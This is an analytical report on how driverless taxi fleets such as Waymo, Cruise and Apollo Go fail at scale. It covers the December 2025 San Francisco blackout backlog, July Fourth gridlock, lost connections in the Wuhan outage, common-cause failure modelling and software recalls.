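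The total rose sevenfold from 2024 to 2025. Dividing by trips or miles in San Francisco would best show whether the rate rose too, but the available trip and mileage totals cover all of California. Fleet size is a cruder substitute. Waymo had about 300 cars available to the public in the city in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *San Francisco Hit Waymo With Hundreds of Traffic Citations in 2024*. Gazetteer SF reports more than 800 cars in the wider Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 in 2026.

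| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week | Fleet | Tickets per car, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 | About 300 (San Francisco) | About 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | Over 800 (Bay Area) | About 5 |
| 1 January to 19 July 2026 | 4,131 | 145 | Over 1,200 (Bay Area) | About 6, if the pace continued |

Tickets per car therefore rose by a factor of about 2.7 between 2024 and 2025. The real increase was probably larger, because the later fleet figures include cars that worked outside the city and so could not be ticketed in it. Tickets per car rose again in 2026, but the increase is so small that it could be due to rounding in the fleet sizes.

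The change in tickets per mile is less certain, because busier cars drive farther and make more stops. But each car would have had to drive about 2.7 times as far in 2025 as in 2024 for tickets per mile to stay level. That seems unlikely, so the rate probably rose per mile as well as per car. Part of the rise could be due to the city's parking officers ticketing driverless cars more often for the same behaviour.

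## When many cars need human help at once

A remote assistant or a roadside crew can deal with most stalls one at a time. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested help within a few hours that the company could not respond promptly. Cars waited at dark traffic lights, and some blocked fire crews, an ambulance and buses.

The fullest accounts are two filings to the CPUC. Waymo's, submitted on 30 January 2026, gives totals for the fleet but no locations or durations. SFMTA replied on 13 February for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, with exact times and places for reported incidents only.

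### Noon to 6 pm

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of its customers in the city, according to Fortune. Fire crews were called at 2:18 pm, but Waymo had detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they had no notable trouble in the first hours.

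The city's records show problems earlier than Waymo's account does. At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units in. Dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at roughly 3 pm. At about the same time, Waymo started returning cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, since one car could have blocked a fire scene while the fleet was mostly handling the outage. But by mid-afternoon the company had good reason to know the outage was large.

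At about 5 pm, requests to the remote assistants rose far above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions.

An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm for an address near Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, then again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would get there. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

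At 5:32 pm, firefighters left for a fire near Grant Avenue. That same minute, the city messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area, and it sent another message at 5:37. A Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. Dispatchers called the hotline at 5:43 about a car fully blocking Grant Avenue, and one of them was still on hold ten minutes later. At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about what was presumably the same car, and he kept texting over the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

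Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

### After the suspension

The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Some may describe cars that had stopped earlier, but a suspension also leaves hundreds of cars on the street that still have to park or return to a depot. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to depots in waves. On the way, a car may have to cross more dark junctions, and it can request help at each one.

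Dispatchers placed 31 calls to the hotline between roughly 3 and 8 pm. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, or about five minutes each, and dispatchers spent a large majority of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers also received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and most of those had nothing to do with driverless cars.

The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency operations centre, so the power cut exposed an existing weakness on a larger scale.

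The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports involved several cars. In seven incidents, a Waymo blocked a Muni vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon, except in areas that still had no power.

### Counting cars and counting stops

Waymo reported that 829 cars operated in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more there in that time. That is an average of nearly two stops per car.

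Several accounts have confused the number of events with the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis". SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 had stalled, and a New York Times article carried by The Star put the number of frozen cars at nearly 1,600. These car counts are impossible, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area and about 1,000 in the whole city, by Axios' count. A single car that waited too long at three junctions counts as three events.

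Waymo has not disclosed how many different cars stopped. The number is presumably between 62, the number of retrievals the company told KQED about, and 829. Hoodline (2025) wrote of "hundreds", which is probably right.

After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The rest needed manual retrieval. Waymo's spokesperson reported 62 retrievals, SFCTA reported at least 63, and SFMTA calculated as many as 64 from the percentage. Some of the retrieved cars had parked where they didn't block traffic.

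The 96% figure does not show how quickly the cars got moving again, because a car that drove on after 40 minutes counts as resolved just like one that drove on after two. Neither filing gives the length of the stops, and according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The filings conflict on how often emergency crews had to move a car themselves. The city's figure of at least four seems more reliable than Waymo's figure of two, because it comes from the crews who moved the cars.

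### A precaution from a smaller fleet

Waymo published an explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, three days after the blackout. When one of its cars reaches a dark signal, the software sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. During this blackout, the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them.

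Checking with an assistant made sense for a small fleet, because misreading a junction without lights is risky, a second opinion takes a few seconds, and an assistant is nearly always available. Waymo then added hundreds of cars. Each car may have behaved as before, but a citywide blackout could now produce many more requests. Smaller outages didn't reveal the problem because the assistants always had time to spare. By December 2025, Waymo had more than 100 million miles of driverless experience but had apparently not faced a blackout large enough to overwhelm its staff.

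Normally, cars stall and request help for unrelated reasons, so a small reserve of staff is enough. During a blackout, many cars request help at the same time for the same reason.

The cars handled most of the dark signals. Waymo counted more than 7,000 successful crossings that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, which Waymo denies, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. But that count does not separate immediate crossings from those made after a long wait, so it cannot show how smoothly traffic moved.

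Failed mobile networks may also have made things worse in places. Axios reported early on that the power cut had knocked them out along with the traffic lights, and a car without a data link cannot reach an assistant even if one is free. But network failure is unlikely to be the main cause, because Waymo received a surge of requests, which could only have come from cars that were still connected.

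### A worked example of the backlog

A simple calculation shows how a moderate excess of requests can stop a large part of a fleet. The inputs are invented, except for the 829 cars. Waymo has reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide, but it has not published how many were helping San Francisco that evening, how often the cars requested help or how long each answer took. The calculation also assumes that all 829 cars were on the road at once, which probably overstates the demand.

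Suppose each car requests help after every four minutes of driving, then stands still until an agent has dealt with the request. There are 70 agents, and each takes 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can clear 140 requests a minute.

If all 829 cars were driving, they would send about 207 requests a minute, which is more than the agents can handle. A queue forms. Cars in the queue are not driving, so they send no new requests, and the flow of requests falls as the queue grows. It settles when the number of new requests equals the number that the agents clear:

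cars driving ÷ 4 = 140, so cars driving = 560

The other 269 cars are stopped. Agents are helping 70 of them, and 199 are waiting. Agents clear 140 requests a minute, so the average stop lasts about 1.9 minutes (269 / 140).

| Case | Driving | Being helped | Waiting | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 829 cars, 70 agents | 560 | 70 | 199 | 1.9 minutes |
| Twice the fleet (1,658 cars), 70 agents | 560 | 70 | 1,028 | 7.8 minutes |
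| 829 cars requesting half as often, 70 agents | About 780 | About 49 | Almost none | 30 seconds |
| 829 cars, 110 agents | About 737 | About 92 | Almost none | 30 seconds |

If the fleet doubles without added staff, the agents can still keep only 560 cars driving. About 1,098 cars are then waiting or being helped, roughly four times as many as before. The average stop grows from just under the two-minute threshold for a stoppage event to nearly eight minutes.

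Long queues appear suddenly as a fleet grows. With these numbers, the agents can support 630 cars (560 driving and 70 being helped) with hardly any queue. Every car beyond that adds one to the queue, so a fleet a third larger has about 200 cars waiting. An operator whose fleet had grown from 300 cars to 600 might have seen several blackouts pass without difficulty and concluded that the system worked.

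The same threshold makes the problem fairly easy to fix. If the 829 cars each request help every eight minutes instead of every four, they send only about 98 requests a minute and the backlog almost disappears. Raising the number of agents to about 110 would have much the same effect, because an agent would usually be free.

The backlog also forms quickly. If the whole fleet is driving when the requests begin, about 250 cars are stopped within ten minutes, close to the eventual 269.

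This calculation understates the problem because it assumes that cars never block each other. In San Francisco some did, as Stanford CIS noted from pictures of the jams, so an assistant might have to free one particular car before others could move. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time on cars that are still blocked in. A stopped car may also hold up traffic behind it, and other robotaxis in that traffic may request help too.

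### Koopman's diagnosis and Waymo's changes

Two days after the blackout, Koopman told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble.

Waymo's later explanation largely supports his account of the cause, since the company had designed the cars to wait. But the distinction between software and operations is not sharp here, because the rule that made the cars wait was part of the software, and changing it was one of the remedies.

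His point about timing is harder to judge. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after requests surged. If a backlog forms as quickly as it does in the example, a manager who waits to see one has already missed the best moment to act. To decide earlier, Waymo would have had to rely on other signs, such as the dark traffic signals at noon or the loss of power at its own facilities at 3 pm. Noon would probably have been too early, because the outage looked manageable and a company that suspends rides for every local power cut will often strand riders for no benefit. By 3 pm the case for suspending rides, or at least taking many cars off the road, was much stronger.

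Waymo's public position shifted somewhat over the winter. In its January filing, the company called the blackout a "novel challenge" and argued that it raised no safety or reliability issues for the CPUC to address in its rulemaking. It apologised at a hearing before city supervisors on 2 March. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, accepted full responsibility for what he called communication gaps.

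By the end of January, the company had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It had also added a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there receive this information and need fewer confirmations before they cross.

Marking the region looks like the more valuable change, because it reduces the number of requests. In the worked example, halving them eliminated the queue. Marking the region also removes some of the human checking that Waymo once thought necessary, so the cars must more often recognise a dark signal and judge the cross traffic by themselves. This is a good trade if, as Waymo says, the cars can already recognise dark signals confidently in most contexts. An alert helps only if staff act on it within minutes, and Waymo has not said what they would do or how quickly.

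Cooper also told the supervisors that Waymo had improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added. SFCTA's summary of the hearing mentions more training for emergency hotline staff and a triage system for deciding which problems to handle first. Triage could help with cars that block other cars if it accounts for each car's location.

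One supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, objected that some of the assistants work in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. That seems right, since the length of a queue depends on how many people are answering and how fast. Jain also said that Waymo adjusts the number of assistants to demand, which is less convincing because there were too few in December. Another supervisor, Myrna Melgar, thought the company's support was adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. That is a fair description, because Waymo had staffed the service for requests that arrive independently of one another.

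The hotline needed a separate remedy because neither the alert nor the blackout marker adds staff to answer calls. A state law requires that, from 1 July 2026, emergency workers be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

### July Fourth 2026

Three days after that deadline, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's northern waterfront to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. To prepare, Waymo sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and agreed to limit where riders could hail a car. The fire chief told the New York Times that Waymo also had a team ready to drive stuck cars away.

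The centre was still receiving reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show began at 9:30 pm. Several had run out of battery, and tow trucks could not get through the traffic to reach them. It took two hours to clear them, according to a letter from the city's emergency management department described in The Star.

After the fireworks, the crowd tried to leave while the bridge was closed. More than 30 Waymos were stuck in a parking area for the event, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* describes videos of others standing in long lines or in a roundabout. Some drivers spent more than three hours stuck behind them. Waymo refused to say how many of its cars had trouble, so there is no way to tell whether this outage was larger than the one in December.

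The drained batteries added a problem that the December accounts do not mention. An electric robotaxi uses power even when stopped, so in a long enough jam, a car that could have driven away runs out of charge and needs a tow. The fleet is then short of tow trucks, which have to get through the same jam, rather than remote assistants, who can clear a simple request in seconds. Waymo said many of its cars did leave by themselves once the congestion eased.

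Accounts differ on how much of the jam the cars caused. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) quotes a letter to the state in which Lurie wrote that Waymos had struggled even before the show. He wrote that by the end they were blocking key streets and Muni shuttles were stuck in the gridlock. Streetsblog SF's opinion piece *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit Behind the July 4th* (2026) instead blames the crowd and the lack of public transport. The area has no rail connection, and trips that normally take 30 minutes took two to three times as long. SFMTA's streets director said the transport system "simply could not handle" the number of people.

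Both explanations are probably partly right. A crowd of that size would have jammed those streets without any robotaxis. But human drivers usually move up when a gap opens, while a robotaxi with a flat battery, or one waiting for an assistant, stays where it is. In heavy traffic, one stopped car can hold up many working ones. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, has seen long lines of Waymos stop because the first car couldn't determine how to proceed.

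The December fixes were poorly suited to this problem. According to accounts of the evening, crowds, closures and traffic caused it, not dark signals, so the new alert probably had nothing to detect and there was no blackout to mark. Extra assistants could have helped cars that could not determine how to proceed, but not cars with no room to move.

They also could not have helped a car that had lost its connection. Many people in the area reported losing mobile phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Koopman told the station that a car without communications "can't get the help, and it's stuck". He added that with only a few dozen assistants, Waymo could not free 100 cars at once even if they were all connected. He had identified the same weakness in December, when the trigger was different.

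Keeping cars away from the waterfront, or withdrawing them once the first ones stalled, would have helped more than any of the December changes. Waymo had restricted pick-ups, but this evidently left enough cars in the area to cause trouble. The company pointed out that it had served other big events without such problems, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. Those successes are some evidence that it can handle crowds, but an event with good transport links is much easier to serve than a crowd of 100,000 with few ways out.

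### The storms of November 2026

San Francisco does not seem to have had another blackout as large as the one in December 2025, so the blackout marker and the alert have not had a comparable public test. The closest event was on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance. It then paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole streets, and the water disabled another elsewhere in the city.

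Five days later, Waymo went further and paused its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. This is close to what Koopman recommended after the blackout. It suggests that the company has become more willing to stop service early, and the small number of stalls reported on 18 November is consistent with that.

Pausing service before a storm is weaker evidence that the cars or the support staff would cope better under pressure. Keeping the fleet in its depots stops it from blocking streets but doesn't show how it would have handled the storm. For riders, a pause is still a fleet-wide outage, although it does far less harm to everyone else. Operators also get a forecast before a storm but not before a substation fire, although in December 2025 Waymo had about five hours between the first dark traffic signals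 and the surge in requests.

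## When systems shared by the whole fleet fail

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had too few assistants to answer its cars promptly, but it could still reach most of them. An operator can also lose its connection to the cars. On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while the cars sat stopped in San Francisco's streets, according to WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Extra assistants would not have helped, because staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the riders or open the system they used to steer stopped cars to the side of the road.

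### How a car that can drive ends up stopped

A car that loses its connection can still steer and brake. It stops because the company has programmed it not to drive for long without supervision. In a common design, the car and a server exchange short messages every few seconds. If no reply arrives within a set time, the software treats the connection as lost and begins bringing the car to a minimal risk condition.

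A car reacts in the same way to several different faults because in each case it receives no valid reply. The mobile network may be down or overcrowded, the server may have crashed, or the server may be running but rejecting every car because a security certificate has expired. The faults can affect very different numbers of cars, though. A broken phone mast cuts off cars in a few streets, while a failed server cuts off every car that depends on it, wherever the cars are.

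The effect of a lost connection also depends on how long a car may drive without one before it must stop. A five-second limit would stop cars in tunnels, while a five-minute limit would let them drive through most brief gaps. But every car in a fleet normally has the same limit, so a six-minute server failure would still stop nearly all of them at about the same moment.

A bad central update can stop cars even while the connection works. Operators send their cars new maps, road closures and changes to the operating domain. If an update draws a boundary in the wrong place, cars may treat an ordinary street as off limits. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily's article *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). It is unclear whether the fault stopped cars on the road or the company halted them as a precaution.

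### What a disconnected car can do

When a car loses its connection, the least disruptive choice is to keep driving, which is clearly right for a gap of a few seconds. Longer gaps are riskier because the car cannot get remote help at a confusing junction, a rider who falls ill cannot reach the operator, and the operator cannot direct the car away from a fire. Driving on may also break the rules, since California requires operators to certify that each driverless car has a two-way link connecting the car and its passengers to an employee who supervises it remotely. Bryant Walker Smith told WIRED that Cruise might have violated its permits by losing that link.

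The car could instead finish its current trip and accept no more. That gets the rider to their destination and limits how long the car drives unsupervised, although a trip across a large city can take an hour. It also spreads the cars over many destinations, so they are less likely to block one street. Each car then still needs somewhere legal to wait until the connection returns.

Pulling over ends the unsupervised driving sooner, but the car needs free space and an accurate picture of its surroundings. That picture was wrong in Cruise's October 2023 crash. Cruise told the CPUC that the car detected a collision and stopped, then dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over "to avoid causing further road safety issues". A lost connection did not cause that crash, and a car with working sensors that has hit nothing is in a far better position to pull over. The crash is a reason to check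 for hazards before moving, but only a weak argument against pulling over when the connection drops.

Stopping in the lane is the simplest response for the software, but it shifts most of the risk to other people. SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) warned the CPUC that such stops can make other drivers brake hard, change lanes abruptly or veer into cycle lanes and crosswalks. The stops can also cause rear-end collisions. These dangers are worse on a fast road, where a rider who gets out has to walk through the traffic.

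A car whose sensors and brakes work should stop in a busy lane only as a last resort. China's first mandatory safety standard for self-driving systems, which takes effect in July 2027, is consistent with this. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, said that a level 4 car's fallback should bring it to rest in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic (唐, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, 2026). A June 2026 draft also required a car to cope using its own onboard system when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails (数智研究社, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026).

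### Cruise's lost connections in San Francisco

On 28 June 2022, about six weeks after the 20-minute outage, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped working over a 90-minute period because they had lost contact with a Cruise server, according to internal messages seen by WIRED. As many as 20 of the cars stood at Gough and Fulton streets for about two hours, according to an eyewitness quoted in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022). At another junction, near Golden Gate Park, a driver caught between Cruise cars escaped by driving over the median. Cruise used remote assistance to recover some of its cars and sent staff to move others, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* (2022).

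Cruise was still a small night service. The permit that the CPUC approved on 2 June covered 30 cars, which could carry passengers only from 10 pm to 6 am and at up to 30 mph (CPUC slides, 2022). Many of the 60 cars must therefore have been out under other permits, presumably for testing. The late hour and low speeds probably limited the harm, since twenty stationary cars at one junction would have done far more damage at 5 pm.

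Accounts conflict on whether the backup systems worked. Cruise's spokesperson, Tiffany Testo, told WIRED that the cars stuck on 18 May "were able to move over" using fallback systems. The internal documents describe cars stopped in the street. Both accounts could be true if only some cars moved over, but Testo did not answer questions about several incidents in which cars had stopped in traffic.

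An anonymous employee had described the problem in a letter to the CPUC that May, which InsideEVs published. The employee wrote that cars regularly became stranded "individually or in clusters." Staff could sometimes guide a car to the side of the road, but in other cases the fallback systems also failed and the car blocked its lane until it was towed. Nobody outside Cruise could check this at the time, but the June outage made it much more credible because the cars at Gough and Fulton had not moved out of the way. The CPUC approved Cruise's permit just over two weeks after the May outage and would not tell WIRED whether it had considered the letter.

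Cruise gave a different cause for the 2023 outage, in which about ten of its cars halted at an intersection. A Cruise manager texted Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, that poor mobile connections had hampered the company's ability to redirect the cars. Autobody News' *Cruise Explains Driverless Robotaxi Traffic Fiasco in San Francisco* also reports that, according to Peskin, Cruise was considering its own mobile network for the city. The stated cause explains why staff could not clear the jam, but not why the cars had stopped.

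A private network would have protected Cruise from crowds using up the public network's capacity, but it would not have helped in June 2022, when the server was the problem. Cruise does not appear to have built a private network before its cars left the streets. It also did not publicly explain why losing one server could strand so many cars, so there is little evidence about whether its engineers fixed that weakness. Fewer cars were stranded in 2023, but that doesn't show the weakness was fixed, because the 2023 fault was of a different kind.

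Crashes, rather than these outages, ended Cruise's service. In August 2023, Cruise agreed to take half its cars off San Francisco's streets after one collided with a fire engine (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s*). The company lost its California permit after the pedestrian crash that October, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

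### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

The largest known outage of this kind happened in Wuhan. At 8:57 pm on a Tuesday, police began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. 数智研究社 estimated 80 to 100. Baidu has not published a figure. According to a summary on Caixin's page, the company had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped, and a larger share of the cars on the road at the time.

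Some cars stopped on elevated roads. Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped abruptly on a raised section of the Third Ring Road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the onboard SOS system responded.

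One other rider reached customer service within seconds of pressing the SOS button, then got out and walked away, FintecDaily reports. Another had to call more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A third got out with the help of passing traffic police and still paid the full fare. When a reporter called, an Apollo Go representative claimed not to know about any widespread malfunction, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

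The police reported no injuries. Videos online showed other vehicles running into the backs of stopped robotaxis, and 数智研究社 also mentions several rear-end crashes. These crashes may have hurt no one, but a hundred cars stopped in traffic at night could easily have caused a serious one.

### What is known about the cause

In a preliminary finding, the police attributed the outage to a "system failure", which could mean a crashed server, a broken connection, a faulty update or an error in the driving software. On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau said that an investigation was under way and that officials would publish the results. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the fixes, according to FintecDaily, and no official findings seem to have appeared since.

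The popular explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped as a precaution. Later articles often state this as fact. 数智研究社 did so in July, and 凤凰网科技 referred to a cloud system failure in August, but neither cited an investigation, so neither article adds evidence.

The original evidence consists mainly of remarks to riders and expert opinion. Riders heard from both the recorded message and customer service that the network was at fault. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet, Jiemian News, that so many simultaneous stops more likely came from a breakdown in communication with the backend than from the driving software. Other analysts were less specific and suspected either abnormal cloud communication or flaws in the system's algorithms (TechNode, 2026).

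The riders' accounts give some support to the network explanation. Lu's car could still drive, since it eventually left the carriageway, so a mechanical fault is unlikely. But at least one SOS call connected within seconds, so the mobile network had not failed everywhere. If a connection problem stopped the cars, it was more likely in Baidu's servers or the link to them. However, one screen displayed a message about an abnormality in the "driving system", which could be a generic warning or a sign of another fault. A problem with the servers or the link to them is the most likely explanation, but it is still a guess.

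Whatever caused the outage, many of the cars stopped in traffic lanes, and customer service was overwhelmed. Restoring a server faster would shorten the next outage, but it would not keep cars from stopping on an elevated road. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over.

Baidu's Apollo Go confirmed a citywide suspension on 1 April, and China then paused new robotaxi permits nationwide (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). In August the cars returned to three Wuhan districts, mostly on quieter suburban roads. In one district, riders could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. That month the company updated its user terms, which now list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as risks that riders accept when they order a car. The terms may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but drivers stuck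 behind a stopped car have not agreed to them.

Shanghai adopted a more practical rule in October 2026. Operators there must send staff to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Meeting that limit for a hundred cars stopped along congested ring roads would require a very large field team.

### The beta-factor model

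Engineers who assess nuclear plants and industrial safety systems have a simple way to describe faults like these. The beta-factor model divides each unit's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

independent failures = (1 − β) × λ

common-cause failures = β × λ

Here β is the share of a unit's failures that come from causes common to all units. In the basic model, a common cause disables every unit at once.

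Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car stops ten times a year, and β is 10%. Nine of each car's ten stops are independent, so the fleet has 9,000 separate stops a year, or about 25 a day. The tenth has a shared cause, so once a year all 1,000 cars stop together.

Engineers then spend two years improving the cars and eliminate 90% of the independent stops. The table compares this with a project that halves the frequency of shared faults without changing the cars.

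| Case | Independent stops per car, per year | Shared stops per car, per year | All stops per car, per year | β | Outages of all 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% | One a year |
| Better cars | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 53% | One a year |
| Better shared systems | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% | One every two years |

Improving the cars cuts the failure rate by 81%, and residents would notice far fewer stalls on ordinary days. But the fleet-wide outage still happens once a year and stops 1,000 cars. β rises to 53% only because there are fewer other failures. Improving the shared systems halves the number of fleet-wide outages but lowers the failure rate by just 5%. An operator judged on stops per mile would therefore have little reason to choose the second project, even though a fire chief might prefer it.

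Shared causes of failure also limit how much a backup can help. Suppose two servers are each down 1% of the time and either can run the fleet alone. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If 10% of each server's downtime has a shared cause, such as a bad update sent to both, they are both down about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year. Cruise's outage of May 2022 was a severe case of this problem. The tool for moving stopped cars became unavailable at the same time as the normal connection, so it could not serve as a backup.

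The assumption that a shared fault stops every car fits that outage, but probably not the one in Wuhan. A shared fault may stop only the cars that use one server, operate in one district or run one version of the software. In the example, one shared stop per car per year could mean a single outage of 1,000 cars or ten outages of 100 cars each. β is 10% in both cases, so it does not determine the size of the worst outage.

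β is also hard to measure. The server failure of June 2022 stopped nearly 60 cars in one night, a large number beside the 92 incidents in San Francisco's log for that year. That suggests shared faults caused a substantial part of Cruise's stops. But one incident can involve several cars, and the city never heard about many of the stops, so the two figures do not yield a value for β.

An operator can learn little from a year without a fleet-wide outage, because such outages are rare. If they occur at random and average one a year, about 37% of years will have none. The same operator would see thousands of independent stops in a year, enough to measure even a small improvement in the cars.

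## Software defects shared by every car and the recalls to fix them

Unlike a server failure, a defect in the software that every car runs usually affects one car at a time, as each meets the situation that triggers it. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. The software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's path, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Manufacturers write these reports, so this explanation is Waymo's own.

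Most of the defects in Waymo's recalls make a car keep driving when it should stop or steer away. Although these defects don't stall the car, they still reduce service because the company may have to keep its cars off certain roads, or out of certain weather, until it has a fix.

### From an incident to a recall

Each Waymo recall covers a range of software versions. Recalls of robotaxi software do not send any car to a workshop, and Waymo has no customers or dealers to notify because it owns all the affected cars. In five of its eight recalls, Waymo had already replaced the affected versions in every car before it filed the report.

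A minor accident in 2024 shows the usual steps toward a recall. On 21 May, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's Field Safety Committee took up the case the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together for such a collision. The pole had to stand within the road where the map showed no hard edge around it. The perception software had to give it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The pole also had to be in the car's path, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. Each condition is ordinary, but the combination is rare enough for the defect to go unnoticed for a long time.

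Waymo installed new software on every car between 29 May and 3 June, and a corrected map by 6 June. The company's Safety Board, which decides on recalls, chose on 5 June to report the defect, and Waymo filed the report on 10 June. The whole process took 20 days.

When a repair will take longer, the company can temporarily restrict where and in what conditions its cars drive. This is quicker than writing new code because the company sets those limits centrally. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to avoid conditions in which its cars were more likely to encounter flooded high-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall in May.

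Some shared defects take years to repair. Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo says it was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. On 7 November 2024, the company began installing the update that completed the repair, which took seven weeks to reach every car. The last of the 16 collisions happened during those seven weeks, and Waymo did not report whether that car had the new software. The company wrote only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. It filed the recall more than four months after updating the last car.

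Waymo has taken between five days and seven weeks to roll out recall repairs, and a mistake in new software can spread just as fast. A company can release software in stages so that errors appear in a few cars first, but this mainly catches frequent errors. Suppose a new fault causes one failure every 500,000 miles (an invented figure), and the company first gives the release to 5% of a fleet that drives four million miles a week. Those cars cover 200,000 miles in the first week, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the fault causes no failures that week. Once every car has the release, the fault will cause about eight failures a week.

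### Counting Waymo's recalls

Federal filings show that Waymo filed six recalls between February 2024 and June 2026, two in each calendar year. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counted the June 2026 recall correctly. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) called it the fourth in 28 months, which is the right period but omits two filings.

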